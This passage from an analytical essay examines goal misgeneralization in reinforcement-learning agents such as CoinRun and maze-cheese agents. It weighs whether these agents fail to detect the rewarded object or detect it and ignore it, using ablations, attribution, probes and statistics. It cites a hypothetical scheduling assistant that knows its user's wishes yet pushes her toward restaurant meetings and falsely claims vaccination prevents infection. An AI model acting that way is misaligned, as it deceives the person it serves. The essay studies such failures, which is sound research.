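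The simplest reading is still that Koch and colleagues' agent was slightly drawn to the coin. It had touched coins many times in training, always just before a reward, so a weak tendency to move towards them may plausibly have survived. This reading gives some support to the claim of retained capability, since a network whose actions change when a coin is visible detects the coin to some degree. It also complicates the preprint's description of the failure, which was that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely".

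### Why a null result cannot separate blind from indifferent

The result from Shah and colleagues is the clearer of the two, and it supports their description of the agent's goal. An agent that collects no more coins when it can see them than when it can't is not pursuing coins. But the test does not show that the agent is capable of collecting them, which their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires.

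Hiding the coin does not change the behaviour of an agent that cannot see it or of one that sees it but is indifferent to it, because neither acts on the coin. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two agents, and running more episodes would only make the null result more precise.

Suppose researchers run one agent through the same 1,000 changed levels twice, first with the coin visible and then with it hidden. With the coin hidden, the agent collects 300 coins by accident. The table gives four possible results for the run with the coin visible. All of these numbers are invented.

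| Coins collected when visible (invented) | Coins collected when hidden (invented) | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 305 | 300 | Seeing the coin makes little or no difference to the total. The agent may be blind or indifferent. |
| 450 | 300 | The coin affects the agent's actions, so the agent is not completely blind to it. It still misses most coins. |
| 950 | 300 | The agent can find and reach moved coins, and it does so. Its goal has carried over to the changed levels. |
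| 200 | 300 | The coin affects the agent's actions but drives it away, perhaps because the network treats the coin as an obstacle. |

If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference in the top row is about 20 coins. A gap of 5 could easily arise by chance, though it is also compatible with a true advantage of up to about 45 coins. The gap of 150 in the next row is about seven standard errors, which would be very hard to attribute to chance.

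A result of 450 against 300 would still not prove that the network recognizes coins. It might respond to any bright object in an unusual place, and some of those responses might happen to carry it into the coin. Researchers could check this by replacing the coin with a different object of the same size and colour. If the agent moved towards that object just as often, its response would not be specific to coins.

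Misses, meaning runs in which the agent reaches the end without the coin, are a poor measure on their own. Suppose that in 1,000 runs with the coin hidden, the agent collects the coin 300 times, misses it 650 times and dies 50 times. With the coin visible, it misses only 500 times. If it now collects the coin 450 times and still dies 50 times, the coin attracts it, which counts in favour of a retained ability to get the coin. If it still collects the coin 300 times but dies 200 times, the coin has disrupted its play, and the drop in misses doesn't count in favour of that ability.

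Similar totals can also hide an effect. An agent that sees the coins might collect 60 that it would have missed if they were hidden, and miss 55 that it would have collected, which raises its total only from 300 to 305. Comparing the runs level by level would reveal this. Researchers could also fix all the random numbers, both in the game and in the agent's choice of actions. Until the agent touched the coin, the two runs would then differ only if seeing the coin had changed an action, and the first difference would mark the frame where that happened.

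## Judging whether reaching the wrong place shows the agent could reach the right one

Hiding the coin cannot tell a blind agent from an indifferent one, so the case for retained capability in CoinRun rests largely on an inference from what the agent does well. Most of the other demonstrations rely on the same inference:

1. On the changed levels, the agent reaches the proxy skilfully.
2. Reaching the neglected object requires that skill.
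3. So the agent could have reached the neglected object.

Langosco and colleagues write in a caption that the agent's "capability for solving the levels generalizes" while its goal of collecting coins does not. But solving a CoinRun level means getting the coin, and the agent often fails to do that on the changed levels, so the capability that carried over is the ability to cross the levels.

The argument also depends on an ambiguity in the word "requires". Getting a coin in the middle of a level requires jumping in the sense that an agent that cannot jump will rarely get one. The conclusion that the agent could get the coin follows only if jumping and dodging are also sufficient, or if the agent has whatever else is needed.

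### Skilful compared with what

Calling an agent skilful means comparing it with something less skilled, and Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *CoinRun*. Several of them worked for Aligned AI, a company whose algorithm the paper promotes, but the comparison does not depend on that algorithm. They trained a standard agent on the same number of levels and for as long as Koch and colleagues had, then tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. They also tested a policy that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. The trained agent got the coin on 59.13% of levels, and the random policy got it on 55.50%.

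With 50,000 levels per policy, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so chance does not explain a gap of 3.63 points. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was just better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. A weak attraction to coins would also produce a gap. Their comparison cannot separate these explanations because the two policies differ both in skill and in whether they use the screen. Hiding the coin from a single agent, by contrast, changes only what that agent sees.

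The trained agent collected only about 7% more coins than a policy that jumps at random (59.13 / 55.50 = 1.065), which is a surprisingly small gap if the agent is much more skilled. If both policies touched the same share of the coins they came to, the agent came to only about 7% more coins. Or it may have got much further and jumped over more coins on the way. Armstrong and colleagues report how many coins each policy collected but not how often each reached the end, which would show how skilled the trained agent was. The videos are still a good reason to think that the agent crosses the levels skilfully, but the coin totals add little to that evidence.

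A coin in the middle of a level can also be easier to reach than the end, since the agent only has to survive as far as the coin. On one level that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the standard agent stays on the left and never goes near the monsters. The agent trained with their algorithm jumps straight to the coin and finishes the level before the monsters get close. The standard agent's failure to reach the end of that level therefore doesn't prove that it couldn't reach the coin. Neither success nor failure at reaching the end is reliable evidence of whether an agent could reach the coin.

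### What a moved coin demands

The table compares what an agent needs to reach the end of a CoinRun level with what it needs to get a coin that someone has moved.

| Ability | To reach the right-hand end | To get a moved coin |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping over gaps and obstacles | Needed | Needed for any that lie before the coin |
| Dodging moving enemies | Needed | Needed for any that lie before the coin |
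| Timing a jump | Needed | Needed |
| Detecting a coin away from the end wall | Not needed | Needed unless the coin lies in the agent's path |
| Choosing a platform | Needed only where some platforms lead nowhere | Needed where the coin is above or below the usual route |
| Stopping or turning back | Rarely needed | Needed if the agent overshoots |
| Remembering a coin that has left the view | Not needed | Needed if the agent has gone too far to see it |

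Koch and colleagues' network has no memory, so it certainly lacks the last of these abilities. On levels where it keeps running until the coin leaves the screen, the claim that it could have collected the coin holds only while the coin is still on screen.

The agent may also lack a less obvious ability, turning back. It can press left, but it had little reason to in training because everything worth reaching was to the right. A screenshot from Armstrong and colleagues shows their standard agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin sits on the ground behind it. Lack of memory cannot explain this, since the coin is on the screen. The agent may not detect the coin, it may not have learned to turn around when it sees one, or it may be indifferent to the coin.

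The agent trained with the company's algorithm goes back for the coin on this level, so going back is possible there. But that agent sees the last two frames and a record of its actions, and it had further training on levels with moved coins. Its success shows that a differently trained network can go back for the coin, but not that the standard agent could have done so.

Choosing a platform to reach a coin is a different kind of decision from those that training rewarded. An agent heading for the end can take any safe platform that leads onward. To reach a coin on the upper platform, it has to commit to that platform early, sometimes with a harder jump, and the coin is the only reason to do so. Being able to survive either route does not show that the agent can choose between them based on where the coin is.

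### Why pressing right can look competent

A policy that pressed right on every frame and jumped whenever a gap, saw or enemy was just ahead would clear the obstacles on the changed levels and reach the wall. It would look purposeful the whole way, although it only had to detect nearby hazards.

An agent that plays well but runs past the coin looks competent partly because viewers judge it as they would a person. A person who played this well would almost certainly have seen the coin, because people who can time a jump over a saw can also recognize a coin. A network acquires abilities only to the extent that training makes them useful or produces them as a by-product, so one that times jumps perfectly may have nothing that responds to a coin on its own.

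Success at a proxy is weaker evidence that an agent could pursue the intended goal if the agent learned the proxy because it was easier. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that training favours going to the end of the level because the policy is simple in terms of actions, since the agent just moves as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues likewise expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, in some cases because they depend on simpler features. If so, we would expect even a network that never learned the harder task to succeed at the proxy. The agent may still be able to detect the coin, since a network can learn to detect an object without relying on it.

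### Cases in which the two tasks share more

Reaching the proxy is stronger evidence that an agent could reach the neglected object when the two tasks require more of the same abilities. In CoinRun, reaching the end of a level requires little of what reaching the coin does, because the end is always in the same direction and the agent needs no information about where it is.

Commenting on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi remarked that navigating to the top right corner of a maze seems significantly more complex than always moving right. The mazes come from Kruskal's algorithm, which in its usual form leaves exactly one route between any two squares. That route often leads away from the corner before it leads back, so an agent that only pressed up and right would soon get stuck. An agent that reliably reaches the corner in unfamiliar mazes can therefore find its way through them.

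Finding the way to the top right corner of the maze is a narrower ability than finding the way to any square. The agent could learn which branch leads to that corner at each junction without learning anything that would work for another destination. To get cheese from a dead end halfway along, it would have to leave its usual route at the correct junction, which it could identify only from the position of the cheese. Reaching the corner is therefore strong evidence that the agent can interpret the layout of walls and passages, weaker evidence that it can plan a route to an arbitrary place, and almost no evidence that it can detect cheese.

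Reaching the wrong place and reaching the right one require the most similar skills when the agent has to choose between two objects. In the maze with a gem, the researchers trained the agent on a randomly placed yellow gem, then tested it with a yellow star and a red gem, also randomly placed. No fixed direction or corner would have worked in training, so the agent had to find something by sight and steer towards it. When it goes to the star, it uses the route-finding that the red gem would also have required. In the 2022 version of the test, which used different shapes, the only path to the agent's preferred object sometimes went through the other one, so the agent reached both on those levels.

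If the two objects stood next to each other at the end of the same passage, an agent that reached one would have shown that it could travel to the other, and only its choice would need explaining. The agent still might not recognize the red gem as a gem. It may have learned to look for yellow, in which case it might not distinguish a red gem from its surroundings. It is also not obvious that the red gem was the right choice, since the training reward never settled whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to pursue the shape.

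### When success at the proxy is strong evidence

These cases suggest that success at the proxy is evidence of an ability needed to reach the neglected object only if an agent without that ability would have done worse at the proxy on the same levels. This has to be checked separately for each ability, and the evidence is strong if the agent without it would have done much worse.

Bayes' rule gives the reason. When an agent succeeds at the proxy, the odds that it has some ability change as follows:

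odds after = odds before × P(success | ability) / P(success | no ability)

Suppose, using invented figures, that CoinRun agents that can jump reach the end of 90% of levels, while agents that cannot jump reach the end of 2%. Seeing an agent reach the end of a level then multiplies the odds that it can jump by 45. But if agents that detect moved coins and ignore them reach the end 90% of the time, and so do agents that do not detect them, then seeing an agent complete any number of levels does not change the odds that it detects the coins.

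The ratio could even fall below 1. Some agents that can steer towards coins will sometimes do so, and touching a coin ends the level before they reach the wall. They would therefore reach the wall in fewer levels than blind agents with the same jumping skill. So an agent that reaches the wall very consistently is, if anything, slightly more likely to lack the ability to go for coins.

The rule works only if the abilities are specific enough. "Navigation" covers both getting to a corner and getting to a piece of cheese, so the label makes the tasks seem to share more than they do. Shah and colleagues use a similarly broad label in an example from outside reinforcement learning. An image classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow, and it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow and "husky" otherwise. Their table lists the intended goal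 as detecting wolves, the learned goal as detecting snow, and the capability as "image feature detection".

If the capability is defined that broadly, the classifier clearly has it. But it could detect snow perfectly without being able to tell a wolf from a husky on grass, as the intended goal requires.

### What a good description of the agent establishes

Rohin Shah called CoinRun "particularly clear" in a comment on a summary he had drafted for the *Alignment Newsletter*. The summary supports this judgment with the fact that the agent still competently avoids obstacles and enemies. jbkjr and Langosco set out to show that a trained agent can perform poorly when conditions change and still take useful actions. For that purpose, it is enough that the agent keeps dodging enemies while earning little reward.

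The evidence is insufficient if "capabilities" includes the ability to get the coin. The word's meaning can shift easily. In the slides for their ICML talk, Langosco and colleagues say that the agent is capable, is goal-directed, and still fails, but they don't say what it is capable of. Their description therefore fits both an agent that could have collected the coin and one that could only have run past it.

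Jacob Hilton judged that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level, and this is hard to dispute. With this description, one can predict the agent's path on a new level far better than by expecting it to look for the coin. The description also fits the agent's failure to turn back. Langosco and colleagues needed nothing more, as they considered it enough to show that a plausible proxy objective exists.

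However, a description of what an agent does is not evidence of what it could do instead. Suppose a visitor to a foreign city takes the same bus to the last stop every day. "She is going to the last stop" accurately describes her trips and lets us predict tomorrow's, but it doesn't show whether she can read the names of the other stops. To find out, we would have to see her try to get off somewhere else or test her reading directly.

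Another weakness of explaining behavior by goals is that the explanation depends on assumptions about what the agent perceives. An agent that wanted only coins, but treated the far end of a level as the place where coins are, would also appear to be trying to reach the end.

In the same comment, Hilton raised the possibility that the part of the network associated with coins becomes less active on the changed levels. He therefore did not treat the description as proof that the agent detects the coin.

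### Whether a capable agent would have noticed the ambiguity

A reader who commented on a later post about CoinRun made the opposite objection, that the agent's failure itself shows a lack of capability. The reader argued that an agent able to do science would notice, on the first level where the coin was not at the far right, that its training was consistent with both getting the coin and reaching the far right. It would test both hypotheses by trying each or asking a human, then update its views. On this view, an agent that runs straight to the wall has missed a problem that a more capable agent would have solved. The reader concluded that agents able to do science are unlikely to misgeneralize seriously, and that agents without this ability are less dangerous because they are too limited to improve themselves, with exceptions such as those with superhuman persuasion or control of weapons.

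The CoinRun agent lacks this capability. It gets no reward signal during the test, so it could not find out which option was rewarded even if it tried both.

An agent can collect coins without being able to test hypotheses about the reward. A simple network that detected coins wherever they appeared and steered towards them would collect them on the changed levels, yet it would be as incapable of scientific reasoning as the agent that runs to the wall. Under the DeepMind definition, then, the lack of scientific reasoning does not make the failure one of capability.

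For more advanced systems, the objection assumes that an agent which notices the ambiguity will want to resolve it in its designers' favour. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user's meetings. During the pandemic, it already knows that the user would prefer a video call, so it has no need for an experiment to find out. It still presses her to meet at a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccination makes infection impossible. Because the example is hypothetical, it shows only that an agent could understand the intended goal without pursuing it. Even so, that possibility means that noticing the ambiguity doesn't guarantee that an agent would do the right thing.

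Designers can also supply the missing caution. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every function that fits the training data and deferring to humans where these functions disagree. They warn that a system that acts only when all the functions agree may be too cautious, and that averaging over the functions makes the result depend heavily on the prior. Armstrong and colleagues did something similar in CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and saved images of the first 50 steps of each. Their algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A human could then choose between them by looking at two pictures.

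After 100,000 further steps of training on the reward a human had chosen, the agent collected 71.70% of moved coins. A version without this human choice, which pursued the average of the two candidate rewards, collected 65.42%. Even though a human had settled which goal was right, the first agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Armstrong and colleagues do not break down these misses by cause, so they may come from deaths, errors in the learned reward or a lack of the skills needed to reach moved coins. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it produced the two candidate rewards.

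### Choosing a goal can take capability too

Zhao (2025) questions whether the choice of a goal can be separated from capability at all. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao's doctoral thesis at McGill University, studies agents that generate possible targets for themselves and then decide which to pursue. Zhao argues that "evaluating a proposed target requires capability generalization", because the agent has to work out whether it can reach the target and how. An agent that is bad at this may choose a bad target even though nothing is wrong with what it values.

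One of Zhao's test worlds is a grid with lava, where the agent must find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. The agent cannot drop either item, so once it has the sword, it can never return to a state without one. Around 5% of the targets one planner generated were states the agent could no longer reach, and around 3% were states that could not exist in the game. A planner that accepts such a target may act erratically in pursuit of it. Zhao also describes the reverse error, in which the agent wrongly judges a reachable target unreachable and turns to a riskier one.

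That reverse error would look much like indifference. If a planning agent in CoinRun detected the coin and valued it, but wrongly estimated that it could not make the jump, it would go past the coin to the end of the level. If researchers then forced it to head for the coin, it might well succeed, and they could wrongly conclude that only its goal had been at fault. The actual fault would be the agent's misjudgment of its own abilities, since its goal would have carried over to the changed levels.

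Zhao's argument does not apply directly to the CoinRun agents in these experiments, because they do not generate targets or estimate whether they can reach them. If an agent that does plan this way neglects an object, researchers would need to know whether it had judged the object to be within reach before attributing the failure to its goal, even if they had proved that it could detect the object and travel to it.

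## Checking whether the CoinRun network detects the coin

An agent that cannot detect the coin and one that detects it but does not pursue it would both run past a moved coin, so researchers have looked inside the network for signs of detection. The most thorough study predates the goal misgeneralization experiments. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues analysed an agent they had trained on ordinary CoinRun for about two billion steps. It failed only about one level in 200. Like the agents that Koch and colleagues trained later, it had an actor, a critic and no memory. Because the coin is the only reward, the critic's estimate is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level, reduced slightly for each remaining step.

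### Finding a coin feature

The network processes each image in layers, five of them convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly it responds at each place. Hilton's group focused on the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, because they found the other layers much harder to interpret.

They first worked out how much each response in this layer contributed to the critic's estimate, which researchers call attribution. The simplest method multiplies a response by the estimate's sensitivity to it, meaning how much the estimate would change if the response changed slightly. But that sensitivity can vary as the response grows, so Hilton's group averaged it over the whole range from zero to full strength:

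attribution of a = a × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a)(αA) dα

A stands for all the responses in the layer and a for one of them. F is the part of the network that turns A into the critic's estimate, and α scales the whole layer as it rises from 0 to 1. The attributions in a frame add up to the critic's estimate minus what the estimate would be if every response in the layer were zero. If the response to a coin has an attribution of 0.01, it accounts for one percentage point of the estimate.

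Thirty-two channels at every position in every frame are too many to inspect, so the researchers compressed them. They put the attributions from a few thousand frames into a large table M, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate M as the product of two smaller tables, M ≈ W × H. Each row of H is a feature, a mixture of the 32 channels in fixed proportions, and W gives the amount of each feature at each position. Most features consisted almost entirely of one channel.

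To see what each feature responds to, the researchers collected the image patches that activated it most. The patches for one feature showed coins, and those for other features showed buzzsaws or enemies. Coins usually had a positive attribution and enemies a negative one, as expected of a critic that estimates the chance of success.

This is good evidence that the network responds to coins in their usual place, but weaker evidence that it responds to coins elsewhere. Based on the published layer sizes, each unit in the third layer takes input from a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, more than a third of the image's width. When the coin is beside the end wall, the patch will often include some of the wall, so the feature could be responding to the coin and wall together.

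One of the network's errors hints at this. In a single frame, the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% and then fell back. Hilton's group traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which the network had treated as a coin. With the discount factor of 0.999, a guaranteed reward is worth 95% of its full value when it is 51 steps away and 98% when it is 20 steps away, so the jump was equivalent to the coin moving about 30 steps closer. The error shows that something other than a coin can trigger the response, though one frame is not enough to tell whether the wall contributed.

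Hilton's group suspected that the network recognises objects by small configurations of pixels, because CoinRun does not demand much visual ability. Such shortcuts work on the images the network trained on but can behave unpredictably on others. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar shortcut in agents trained on a yellow gem. The agents seemed to prefer one shape over another because of the colour channel they happened to use to detect the gem. A CoinRun network might likewise respond to a patch of yellow in the right surroundings without detecting coins in general.

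The researchers also proposed a "diversity hypothesis", that a network develops clear features only for things that vary enough in training. They trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two of the researchers judged how many features they could interpret. On average, they could interpret about 20% of the features of networks trained on 100 levels and about 84% for networks trained on 100,000. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven", partly because the judges could sometimes guess which network they were looking at. If the hypothesis is right, there is reason to doubt that the CoinRun network detects moved coins. The layout of ordinary levels varies a lot, but the coin and the end wall always appear together, so training does little to encourage a separate feature for each.

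### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Hilton's group then tested whether the agent really used the features they had found. They edited the network so that the layer after the third one no longer received the buzzsaw feature. If v is the direction in the 32-channel space that corresponds to the feature, the edit multiplies the responses at each position by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves responses unchanged. P removes the part of the responses that lies along v and keeps the rest. The agent still received the full image, buzzsaws included. The researchers made a second edited network without the feature for enemies moving left, and they also ran the original network on levels with invisible buzzsaws. The table shows how often the agent failed a level because of each kind of object, with 10,000 levels per row.

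| Network and levels | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into far more buzzsaws and left its other failures almost unchanged. The agent had therefore been using this feature to avoid buzzsaws, and the edit had not just damaged the network in general.

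The levels with invisible buzzsaws show how much these failures would increase if the agent could not detect buzzsaws at all. Hiding the buzzsaws raised the failures by 31.83 percentage points, while the edit raised them by 12.39, or about 39% as much. With 10,000 levels per row, a gap that large cannot be due to chance, so the edited network must still have detected many buzzsaws in some other way. Hilton's group repeated the edit but could not get beyond about 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities.

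This is a good model for a test of perception because it compares the edited agent with both an agent that sees normally and one that cannot see the object at all. It also shows that failing to find a feature is weak evidence that a network cannot detect an object, since looking only at the removed feature would have missed more than half of the network's ability to detect buzzsaws.

Hilton's group did not run the same experiment on the coin, and neither did the researchers who later moved it. Copying the experiment would not have worked. An agent has to detect a buzzsaw to dodge it, so an agent blind to buzzsaws dies more often. But an agent blind to the coin would still run into it at the end of an ordinary level. On levels where the coin was moved, a standard agent already misses most of the coins that are not in its path, so removing a coin feature could hardly make it do worse.

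Removing a coin feature would be more informative in an agent that goes to coins. Shah and colleagues trained one on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20%, and it then coped with coins anywhere in the level. If the removal lowered that agent's score nearly to what it earns with the coin hidden, researchers would know they had found most of what it uses to detect coins. They could then look for a similar feature in the standard agent, but they might not find one because the two agents were trained differently.

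### The same tools on moved coins

jbkjr and Langosco applied the 2020 tools to the changed levels. They had confirmed that the model Hilton's group published also runs past moved coins, even though its critic seemed to value the coin on ordinary levels. They wanted to know whether the critic still valued a moved coin while the actor ignored it, or whether both ignored it.

On the changed levels, the coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the factorization on these levels, they found several features with many coins among their strongest examples, some together with buzzsaws and some with coloured ground, rather than one clear coin feature. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive". The model seemed sensitive to the coin in some way, but how it detected the coin seemed to depend on the surroundings.

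If that is right, the agent may be partly blind to the coin. It might detect a coin on one kind of ground but not on another, or respond to a coin next to a buzzsaw mainly because of the buzzsaw. Calling the agent simply "blind" or "indifferent" would then be wrong for some levels.

Hilton posted several criticisms of this analysis in a comment. One was that it mixed two versions of the game, since the changed levels lack the grey squares that showed the agent's speed when his group's model was trained. In the 2020 study, the feature that responded to coins also responded strongly to a white speed square, which meant that the agent was moving right at full speed. Removing the squares could therefore change how this feature behaves even if the coin stays where it is. Hilton pointed out that his group had also published a model for the Procgen version, so it was possible to check this.

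Hilton also objected that jbkjr and Langosco had used the changed levels both to choose the features and to measure their attribution. The factorization keeps only the most important features, so it could have left out the old coin feature even if that feature still contributed to the critic's estimate, but less than before. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring the same ones on the changed levels.

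Several features have coins among their strongest examples, but that isn't good evidence of detection either. Hilton noted that these examples are the most extreme cases, so most of them can contain coins even if the feature gives coins only a little weight. In his group's study, every example for one feature contained a buzzsaw, yet the feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

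His most important criticism is that a drop in attribution is ambiguous, because attribution depends both on how strongly the network responds to the coin and on how much that response affects the critic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coin beside the end wall produces a response of 10 and each unit adds 0.3 percentage points to the critic's estimate, so the coin contributes 3 points. If a moved coin contributes only 0.3 points, the response may have fallen to 1, which would mean the network barely detects the coin. Or the response may still be 10, with each unit adding only 0.03 points, which would mean the network detects the coin as well as before but the critic uses that response less.

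Hilton thought the truth was probably a mixture of the two. Researchers could find out by taking the coin feature from ordinary levels and recording how strongly it responds to moved coins. Neither the 2021 post nor the 2022 paper reports this measurement, although it would show more directly than any attribution whether the network detects moved coins.

### Looking for the coin in the critic's estimates

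jbkjr and Langosco got a clearer result by plotting the critic's estimate over one whole episode on a changed level. The estimate rose much more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when it came to the coin. They thought it plausible, though not certain, that the critic reacted to the coin at all.

In the 2022 revision of their paper, Koch and colleagues made a larger comparison using 950 images and found that a visible coin had no discernible effect on the critic's estimate. This is much better evidence than a single episode, and it makes a strong response to moved coins unlikely.

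A weak response is harder to rule out, and even the false coin beside the wall raised the estimate from Hilton's model by only three points. If estimates vary by about 10 points from image to image, and the researchers compared two independent averages over 950 images each, the standard error of the difference would be about half a point. A three-point effect would then show up if it occurred in most images, but might not if it occurred in only a few. An average would also hide the effect if the coin raised the estimate in some surroundings and lowered it in others, which is possible if detection depends on context.

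The network may also detect the coin even if the critic doesn't use it. Hilton's group noted that both the coin and a long wall appear at the end of every level. If the critic's estimate should rise by two points when the end comes into view, the network can add one point for the coin and one for the wall, add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and two for the wall. All of these give the same estimates on ordinary levels, so training does not favor any of them. The 950 images fit the last possibility best. They suggest that the critic relies on the wall, but they do not show whether earlier layers respond to the coin.

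Koch and colleagues also published attribution maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect the critic's estimate. They calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would change that estimate, divided each map by its own largest value, and blurred the result. On both the ordinary and the changed levels, the end wall stood out, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did too. Koch and colleagues concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

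They were right to be cautious, because they scaled each map separately, so the same shade can stand for a large effect in one frame and a small one in another. Changing a pixel slightly can also have a very different effect from removing the whole coin. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use such maps to explain agents that play games, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by changing what is in the game. Comparing images with and without a coin is closer to that kind of test, so it deserves more weight than the maps.

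### From the critic to the actor

Nearly all of this evidence is about the critic, but the actor chooses the actions. In his comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Rohin Shah described both the policy and the value function as attending far more to the end wall than to the coin. However, the attributions and the plotted estimates covered only the value function, which is the critic's output. The authors learned what they knew about the actor by watching it play.

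The actor and critic share one image-processing network. If that network did not respond to moved coins, neither output could use them. But a null result for the critic does not show that the network fails to respond to them, because the actor might use a response that the critic does not.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) found that the actor and critic need different information. The study compared agents trained on Procgen games with separate actor and critic networks to agents that used one shared network. Compared with the shared network, the separate actor network held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate critic network held 35% more. An ideal actor only has to distinguish situations that call for different actions, while an ideal critic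 has to distinguish those that differ in value.

In ordinary CoinRun, this suggests that the critic is more likely than the actor to respond to the coin. Seeing the coin helps the critic predict that the reward is close, but the best action is usually to keep going right whether or not the coin is in view. So if the critic doesn't respond to the coin, the actor probably doesn't either. However, the agent in the 2022 paper missed the coin less often than a policy that treats it as invisible, so the actor may respond slightly to the coin even when it has no discernible effect on the critic.

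Researchers could test the actor directly by taking a frame from a changed level, erasing the coin, and comparing the network's action probabilities for the two versions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the actor moves right with probability 0.70 and jumps right with probability 0.25 when there is no coin, and that these become 0.60 and 0.35 when there is a coin on a ledge above. The coin would then change about one action in ten from moving right to jumping right.

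A shift of that size might not change the number of coins the agent collects, because many of the extra jumps would miss. Comparing probabilities could still reveal the shift, and deaths later in the level would not affect the comparison. Researchers could also move the coin within the frame. If the actor jumped more often when the coin was above it and less often when the coin was below, it would have to be using the coin's position.

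*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the study of how neural networks work inside, recommends starting from pairs like this, in which nearly identical inputs lead to different actions. Researchers can then copy the activity of one part of the network from the first run into the second and see whether the action changes. This technique, activation patching, shows which parts are responsible for the different actions. The list also includes the question of whether the 2020 methods can be used to predict the CoinRun failure. That would be a demanding test, because researchers would have to predict what the agent will do when the coin moves from an analysis done on ordinary levels.

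Changing what an agent sees can also reveal errors of perception that look like wrong goals. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes such experiments on an agent that plays Minecraft. In one case, the agent mistook a villager for something else. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but the agent may have been pursuing the same goal as before.

If erasing the coin did not change the action probabilities, the actor would not be using the coin in those frames. This would not settle whether the network detects the coin, since the shared network might detect it without passing anything useful to the actor.

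### Reading the coin's position from the network

A probe could help with that case. It is a simple model that researchers train to read some fact from a network's internal activity while leaving the network itself unchanged. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the linear version as a standard way to measure what a trained network has learned. For CoinRun, a linear probe could estimate how far the coin is from the agent as

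distance = w · h + b

where h is the list of responses in one layer. Researchers would choose the weights w and the constant b to fit frames from some of the changed levels, then test the probe on levels it had not seen. If it could locate coins far from any end wall, the network's activity would contain their position.

A probe's success at locating the coin would mean little by itself, because the coin is in the input image and even an untrained network passes on some of its input. Researchers should therefore fit the same probe to a network with random weights. If the probe worked much better on the trained network, training would have made the coin's position easier to read, which is good evidence that the network detects the coin. If it worked worse, training would have led the network to discard that information.

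A probe can also succeed by reading information that the network never uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from a language model's internal activity. They split that activity into features and ranked the features twice, by how closely each one matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

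They then removed different sets of features and measured how often the model's answer changed between "True" and "False". Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed about 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. These results come from one language model, so they are weak evidence about CoinRun. But they show why a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish whether a network uses the information the probe detects.

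This limitation matters less for testing whether the agent is blind to the coin, because a probe should find unused information about the coin in an agent that sees it but is indifferent to it. The probe would not show that the agent could use that information to reach the coin. To test that, researchers would have to change the network's internal activity and see whether the agent changes course, as others have done with channels that track the cheese in a maze.

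## Checking whether detection can steer the agent in the mazes

Researchers have changed a network's internal activity to see how it affects where an agent that looks for cheese goes in a maze. Nobody has reported doing the same with the CoinRun network to see whether its agent then goes for the coin.

### Cheese in the corner

In the first of their two maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top right corner of every training maze and at a random place in the test mazes. In the test mazes, the agent walked past the cheese and went to the corner. The agent sees the whole maze at every step, so the cheese stays in view even after the agent passes it. Losing sight of the goal and having no memory of it is therefore a possible explanation for the CoinRun agent's behavior, but not for this agent's.

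Langosco and colleagues then made the corner a less reliable guide by placing the cheese at random within a square region in the top right, with sides from 1 square (the corner alone) to 16. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the proxy had become imperfect.

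When the cheese can be anywhere in a larger region, such as 5-by-5, an agent that walks to the corner square and stops will often miss it. An agent that collects the cheese almost every time presumably detects it within that region, but may or may not detect it elsewhere.

### A yellow gem or a red line

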